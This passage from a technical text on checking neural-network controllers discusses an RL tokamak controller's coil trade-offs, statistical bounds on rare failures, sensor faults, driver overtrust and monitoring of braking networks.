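A controller on EXL-50U may have a similar problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained a network to control the plasma's current and position. Its reward averaged three scores, for the current, radial position and height, and the experiments had no penalty for how the network used the coils. On the machine, the network controlled the plasma for up to 650 ms and held the radial position more accurately than the conventional controller did.

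(The size of that improvement is uncertain. The text reports a 41% reduction in the mean squared error of the radial position, but the tabulated errors give 83%. The table is more credible, because its errors roughly match the average offsets and standard deviations that the paper also reports.)

The network achieved this by sending more current through coils PF9 and PF10 and less through PF7 and PF8, because the first pair has more influence on the radial position. But PF7 and PF8 are the main coils for regulating height, apart from the fast coils inside the vessel. Guo and colleagues warn that the new distribution may reduce the vertical stability margin in high-performance plasmas, where vertical movements grow faster. They did not measure this effect.

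The plasma's height could hardly have revealed the problem in the experiment, because a separate conventional controller operated the fast coils throughout and kept the height stable. A safety filter can hide a bad braking network in the same way. The training simulator would not have helped much either, because it modeled the fast-coil system crudely and predicted the height less accurately than the current and radial position.

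The best precaution is to list the limits of every actuator and every other system that shares the plant before testing the controller. The engineer should also ask for an explanation of how the controller reaches its goal. On EXL-50U, the researchers noticed the possible loss of margin by comparing the coil currents with those planned for the conventional controller.

### Failures too rare to appear

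Suppose a controller completes $N$ independent episodes without failing. If its true failure rate per episode is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
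| 3.0 million | One in a million |

The 50 successful runs of Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 17. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3% after the 100 simulations of each stabilised network, and 45% after the five successful runs on a real pendulum.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, an engineer needs about three million episodes without a failure, which would take almost two years of continuous testing at 20 seconds each. If one episode fails, she needs about 4.7 million in total with no further failures. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because 10,000 vehicles that each approach 100 obstacles a day would together average one collision a day.

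The formula also assumes that the test episodes are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that nobody changes the controller afterwards. Three million simulated runs can only bound the failure rate in the simulator. Three million repetitions of nearly the same approach are also weak evidence, because they aren't independent. The engineer also can't count matching states in an agreement check as successful episodes.

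She can reduce the number of tests if she knows when failures occur. Suppose she has proved that the vehicle always stops in time while its gap sensor is working, and long records show that the sensor drops out in one approach out of 1,000. A collision then requires a dropout, so

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{dropout}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{dropout}).$$

Three thousand successful approaches with a dropout would bound the last factor at 0.1%, and the product at one in a million. Bounding the product directly would take a thousand times as many approaches, but the shortcut depends on the proof and on the dropout rate staying the same in service. A deliberate search for bad runs can also find failures that random trials miss, as it did for the fitted pendulum formulas.

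### Faulty sensors

An agreement check usually compares boundaries using the true gap and speed, but the network receives measurements. The engineer's rule never brakes more than 0.75 m before the limit, so a gap sensor that reads 1 m too long makes the rule brake too late at every speed. An error in the speed has a larger effect. If the speed sensor reads 10% too low, then at 20 m/s the network receives 18 m/s and brakes at 36.7 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s.

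Guo and colleagues tested their tokamak controller in simulation by adding random measurement errors, with standard deviations of 2 cm in position and 6,000 amperes in current, and delaying the feedback by 2 ms. The controller kept all three quantities within safe limits, although the height oscillated moderately. The test is useful evidence about noise, but random errors partly cancel over time, while a faulty sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole run.

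On EXL-50U, for example, the control system calculates the plasma's radial position from four magnetic probes by adding two readings, subtracting the other two and dividing by a constant times the plasma current. If one probe has a constant offset, the estimate stays wrong. The network receives only the errors in current, radial position and height, so it can't distinguish a faulty probe from a plasma that has moved. It would push the plasma to the wrong place while the measured position looked correct.

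Known physics can reveal some of these faults. When the constructed vehicle approaches a standing obstacle at 20 m/s, the gap should shrink by 2 m every 0.1 s. If the speed sensor reads 18 m/s, the expected change is 1.8 m, and the mismatch shows that one of the sensors is wrong. This test can't detect a gap sensor that always reads 10 m too long, because the gap still shrinks at the right rate. The vehicle needs a second, independent distance measurement to detect that fault. Testing should include constant offsets, frozen readings and complete dropouts as well as noise.

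### Users who trust the controller too much

An explanation that passes an agreement check can also make the whole system less safe by changing how people supervise it. Suppose the network brakes too late in one approach out of 1,000, and an attentive safety driver catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. Collisions then occur in one approach out of 10,000. If someone tells the driver that the network follows the laws of braking, she may watch less closely and catch only half the mistakes. The collision rate then rises to one in 2,000, although the network has not changed.

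The user study by Shefin and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this, because participants did well on broad questions while relying on an explanation that was often wrong in detail. The evidence is indirect, since answering questions about a controller is different from deciding when to override it.

A company could measure excessive trust directly by putting two groups of drivers in a simulator and giving only one group the explanation. Both groups would face the same approaches, and in a few of them the network would brake too late. The company would count how often each group takes over when it needs to and how often it does so unnecessarily. A good explanation increases necessary takeovers without increasing unnecessary ones. With one late approach per driver, about 25 drivers in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50% in necessary takeovers. Detecting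 a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700 per group.

Until a company has such results, it should tell drivers which conditions the evidence covers instead of telling them that the controller passed. For example, "Tested on dry roads up to 30 m/s" gives a driver a reason to take over in the rain.

### Using agreement to find faults, choose tests and set monitors

Agreement checks are most useful for finding faults that ordinary runs would miss. The two-second network stops safely at any speed below 18 m/s, so a million successful trips in town at 10 to 15 m/s would not have exposed its failure on the motorway. Comparing its rule with $d^*(v)$ exposes it in a few lines of arithmetic. The engineer still has to confirm the failure on the network, but she knows which speeds to try.

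A check that passes can also help her choose tests. Her rule's margin covers its possible error only between 6.3 and 23.7 m/s, so she should focus on speeds outside that range, especially the highest, where a late command does the most harm. She should also measure the brake delay carefully, because even a small increase adds a lot of stopping distance at those speeds.

Once the vehicle is in service, the explanation and the limit can each be used to monitor it. The vehicle can record the gap at every braking command and compare it with the gap the explanation predicts. A persistent difference means the explanation no longer describes the network, perhaps because someone has retrained it or its inputs have changed. The alarm threshold depends on sensor noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, an alarm set at a difference of 0.5 m would sound falsely in about one approach out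 of ten. At 1.2 m, false alarms would fall to about one in 16,000, but a real change of half a metre would usually go unnoticed. Averaging over 25 approaches reduces the standard deviation to 0.06 m, which makes a half-metre change easy to detect.

A monitor based on the limit should check the limit's assumptions. During hard braking, the vehicle can compare its measured deceleration with the 6 m/s² in the formula. On the wet road it would measure 3 m/s², but if it had begun braking at 44 m, the measurement would come too late to prevent the collision. The monitor therefore needs an earlier sign of poor grip, such as wheel slip or the result of a brief brake test on an empty road. Before meeting an obstacle, the vehicle could then slow down and use 76.7 m as its limit at 20 m/s.
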